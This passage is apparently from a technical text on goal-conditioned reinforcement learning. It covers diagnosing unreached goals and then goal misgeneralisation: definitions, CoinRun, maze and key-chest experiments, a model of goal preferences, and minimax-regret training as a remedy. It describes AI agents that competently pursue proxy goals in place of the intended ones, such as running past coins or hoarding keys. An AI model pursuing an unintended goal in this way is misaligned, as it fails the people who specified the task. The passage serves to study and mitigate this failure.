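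If the buffer holds no visits to the region, the designer should check whether a route to it exists. If there is no map, one successful trip by a different method or a human operator proves that the region is reachable, but it may still be reachable even if every method fails.

For a reachable region with no visits, the next step is to command a goal inside it. If the agent arrives, the policy was good enough and the selector caused the miss, as when a selector in the straight corridor commands only cells 0 to 3. Many selectors choose only from achieved goals, so they can't command an unvisited region at all. For these selectors, the useful figure in the log of commanded goals is how often they commanded the cells along the region's border.

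If the agent doesn't reach the goal, the policy has not generalised to it, and the places where its episodes end show where it fails. In the bent corridor, they all end at cell 6. The waypoint test can then show whether the agent lacks practice on part of the route or can travel each part separately but not in sequence.

One region can have several of these problems in turn. A new selector may bring the agent into a room that it then fails to learn, so the tests are worth repeating after each change.

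| Cause | What the tests find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | No route leads there from the start | Leave the region out of the denominator and stop commanding it, or add starts from which the agent can reach it |
| Never commanded | A route exists and the buffer has no visits, but the agent arrives on command | Use a selector that favours rare, reachable goals, or command some goals in the region directly |
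| Commanded, but the policy does not carry over | A route exists and the buffer has no visits, and the agent ends up elsewhere on command | Practise goals along a real route, change how the network encodes goals, or build in a symmetry that truly holds |
| Visited but not learnt | The buffer holds trips from the start into the region, but the policy rarely repeats them | Train more on those trips with relabelling, and check for hindsight bias, dead ends and too small a network |

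## Checking that the agent pursues the intended goal

The coverage tests in the last section show which goals an agent fails to reach, but they reveal less about which goal it is pursuing. The agent that learned to walk to the lamp would pass all these tests if the lamp always stood on the commanded cell.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. It defines this as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it trained on. An incompetent agent also earns little, but it gets stuck or wanders. If the designer specified the wrong reward function, the agent earns a lot by doing what that function rewards.

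| Failure | Behaviour in the new setting | Score on the reward as written |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Incoherent | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Competent | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent | Low |

The same walk to the lamp can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on where the success sensor is. If the designer attached it to the lamp by mistake, the agent is collecting its reward and the designer has to fix the sensor. If it is on the commanded cell, the reward was right and the training data need to change. Both can happen at once, when a flawed reward also generalises badly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

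To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One assumes that the policy seeks some reward $R$, and the other that it is a "device" $d$, a policy with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralises if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

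An experiment in a small gridworld measured how probable each policy's trajectory was under two explanations, one treating the policy as goal-seeking and the other treating it as a device. One policy walked to the place where the goal had been during training. The negative logarithm of its trajectory's probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the trajectory was about eight million times as probable if the policy was goal-seeking. Another policy had memorised a single path and moved at random elsewhere. Its values were 72 under the goal-seeking explanation and 69 under the device explanation, so the device explanation fit better.

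The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the definition also doesn't specify how low a reward has to be to count as low.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could learn to do so with a little further training, much faster than from scratch. If the agent lacks that capability, they count the failure as one of competence.

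### An agent that goes to a look-alike

One of the maze experiments is a hard test of these definitions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it.

The agent clearly navigates competently, but whether its reward is low depends on whether the designer wanted it to collect lines or yellow objects. The researchers call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines. The definition therefore depends on the designer's intention, which the training data do not specify.

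Suppose the designer did want lines. The network receives a colour image that shows both shape and colour, so a little training with red lines would probably correct the agent. Under the stricter definition, from Shah and colleagues, this is still goal misgeneralisation. If the image were so blurred that a line and a gem had the same outline, no further training could teach the agent to pick out the line by its shape. Shah and colleagues would have to call this a failure of capability, but it could still be goal misgeneralisation under the definition from Langosco and colleagues. The stricter definition seems more useful here, because the designer needs a better camera, not different training.

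Some cases fall in between, such as a network that receives the shape but has learned to discard it. How to classify that case depends on how much retraining counts as a little. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional. Neither definition covers an agent that detours through a look-alike and still reaches the real goal, as some did in the experiment with the planted patch, because its reward isn't low.

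### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

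Several goals would explain this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to try to narrow them down. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Its policy had apparently learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". The critic, however, gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. A designer who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

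Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In a maze version, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A little variety in the cheese's position during training helped less here. When the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

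Another game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

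Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose unintentionally. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order and often went ahead. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake. When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was ordinary incompetence and did less damage.

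Goal generalisation can also fail without reinforcement learning. Gopher, an older language model, was given ten worked examples in which the model asked for two unknown values before computing a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was.

These examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it.

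### Why more exploration may not help

In the simplest of these cases, two goals paid equally well throughout training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give this situation a general form. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another goal $\tilde{U}$ if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution $\sigma$:

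$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ used in training}$$

Suppose that the intended goal and $\tilde{U}$ conflict badly in a situation outside the training distributions, and that the training method might produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions. Then it might produce one that pursues $\tilde{U}$ in the new situation, since such an agent is also optimal in training. The result shows only that this can happen. In practice, which goal the agent pursues depends on the network's built-in tendencies, which favoured colour over shape in the maze with the gem.

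More experience of the same ambiguous kind can't change this. In the corridor with a lamp on the commanded cell, an agent that trains only on its commanded goals would get the same reward for reaching the cell as for reaching the lamp in every episode, however evenly it visited the cells. Moving the lamp to a different cell in a few episodes would separate the two goals, even if the agent never left cells 0 to 6. But the reward in those episodes has to come from the commanded cell. If the sensor were on the lamp, those episodes would only reinforce the wrong goal.

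Hindsight relabelling should separate reaching the goal cell from heading for the lamp, without any change to the environment. Suppose the agent passes cell 5 on its way to cell 20, where the lamp stands. The relabelled copy has goal 5 and a reward for arriving at cell 5, but the lamp is still on cell 20, so heading for the lamp no longer earns the reward. Relabelling cannot, however, separate features that always occur together in the achieved goal. If cell 5 always has a green floor, a policy could treat goal 5 as an instruction to find green, and this would go unnoticed until the floor colour changed.

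Training can also include experience that distinguishes the intended goal from other goals, but too rarely to affect what the agent learns. In a gridworld by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so it learned to value shields highly. In 200-step episodes, it soon got rid of the monsters but kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. Its training rewards did contain the information that apples were the goal, since shields had never earned a point. Training on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, fixed the problem.

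Here longer episodes took the agent into new situations, but an agent can also reach them by becoming more skilled. Another of their agents earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave more of them standing.

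Better exploration may even make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model helps the agent make fewer mistakes, but also lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

An estimator that rejects infeasible targets can partly safeguard agents that choose their own. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such an estimator reduces goal misgeneralisation as well as incompetence. It would have removed the sealed room from the goal selector's list but not the lamp, which is easy to reach.

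### How earlier goals shape later ones

If training leaves the goal ambiguous, it would help to predict which goal the agent will adopt. Brown and Young studied this with 108 agents in 8 by 8 mazes, each trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, for 3 million steps each. The agents receive no commanded goal as input, so their goal has to come from training.

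The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent prefers one object to the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. It doesn't measure how well an agent's training predicts its choices.

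Some features influenced the agents' choices much more than others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the walls, mattered least. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses of other colours, while one trained on a red diamond went for red objects.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature even more and learned little about the new feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly strengthened the agent's preference for red, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

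#### A model of the training

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list $w$ of ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. An object has a list of features $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

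where the matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects others. With two objects in the maze, the chances of reaching object $a$, object $b$ or neither are in the proportion $e^{v_a} : e^{v_b} : 1$.

Simulated training raises the probability of reaching the goal, plus a term with weight $\tau$ that stops this probability from going all the way to 1. Without distractors, the process settles when the goal's value is $1/\tau$. Starting from $w_0$, it ends at

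$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks. The model adds exactly this amount and divides it among the goal's features according to how quickly the agent learns them.

For example, let $\tau = 0.5$, so that training stops at a value of 2. Let $S$ be diagonal, with entries 1 for red, 1 for diamond and 2 for cross, and let $w$ start at zero. Training on a red cross splits the value in the ratio of the squared entries, 1 to 4, so red gets 0.4 and cross gets 1.6. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, it values red at 1, so the red cross starts at a value of 1. Training then adds the remaining 1 in the same ratio, 0.2 to red and 0.8 to cross.

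| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

In the third row, the old preference for diamonds remains, red has become stronger, and cross has only half the value it would have had. The red diamond is now worth 2.2 and the red cross 2. When both are present, this agent would reach the old goal first in 52% of episodes and the new goal first in 42%, although it reliably reaches the new goal when that is the only object present. The last row shows that reversing the training order changes the result.

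The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear choices. This accuracy was measured on the data used to fit the model, but prediction error hardly rose on held-out training histories. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance. Accuracy was 77.28% for a version that considers only the last stage and 87.10% for one that includes both stages but ignores their order, so order matters much less overall than the example might suggest.

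Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one run per training history. The strong bias towards shapes is probably specific to image-processing networks. It is unclear whether the results apply to a goal-conditioned agent, which practises many goals in turn and replays old ones from its buffer. This might weaken the influence of its earliest goals.

### Training on the cases that go worst

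A designer who can vary the environment could try to make cases where the intended goal and a wrong goal lead to different behaviour more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without knowing in advance which wrong goal the agent might adopt.

They call each version of the environment a level, $\theta$. The policy can see which level it is in. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the true goal $R$, and the regret is its shortfall from the best possible policy:

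$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A proxy is a wrong goal that the agent might learn in training. A level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level distinguishes them by $C$ if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the optimum on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the situations the agent meets after deployment.

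Ordinary training maximises the average return, but in practice only to within some tolerance $\varepsilon$. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on the distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training may therefore end with this policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. After deployment, the policy can lose more than $\beta C$.

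Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose worst regret over all levels is smallest. Because the policy sees the level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst regret is 0. Any policy whose worst regret is at most $\varepsilon$ also has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels it might meet later. This bound holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

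Suppose a mouse has to find cheese. In level A, which makes up 99% of training, the cheese is in the corner. In level B it is somewhere else. The best possible return is 1 in both, and training stops within 0.05 of the optimum.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average in training | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the cheese a little slowly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
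| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

All three policies pass a test based on average return, and the corner policy even scores higher than the slow one, but the corner policy fails a test based on minimax regret. If 90% of levels after deployment are like B, the corner policy's average return falls to 0.10, while the slow policy still gets 0.98.

Maximising the worst-case return would be less safe than minimising the worst-case regret. If walls sealed off the cheese in some level, every policy would score 0 there, so all policies would have the same worst-case return and we couldn't use it to choose between them. Every policy would also have 0 regret in that level, so the level wouldn't affect which policy minimises the worst-case regret.

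The guarantee holds only if the designer can train on distinguishing levels and the reward there reflects the true goal. If the policy cannot fully observe the level, the bound is looser, because even the best policy then has some regret.

#### Where the practical methods fell short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. The cheese usually lay in the corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second, while the third was a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

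Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised in the corner and chest tasks unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other environments.

The regret-based methods use an adversary that stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. One method, robust prioritised level replay, can store only levels that have come up by chance. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

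The methods failed when distinguishing levels appeared too rarely for the adversary to add them to its store. In the main tests, the changes that ACCEL made could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

A more awkward problem is that calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers found by solving each maze. The practical version instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent opens one and has never opened more. The estimated regret is 0 but the true regret, ignoring discounting, is 2, so the adversary drops a level that the agent still needs to train on. In the chest task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary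 training. The remedy therefore also depends on exploration, because the agent has to find the better behaviour at least once before the estimate can reflect it.

Sometimes the designer has no separating cases to train on. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person whenever they disagree. In the corridor, a policy that reads the goal number and one that follows the lamp would disagree as soon as the lamp moved. Asking at every disagreement could mean asking far too often. The models could also all make the same mistake, and then the person would not be asked. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents that differed only in their random seed consistently learned the same wrong goal, so a group of them would probably all have run past the coin.
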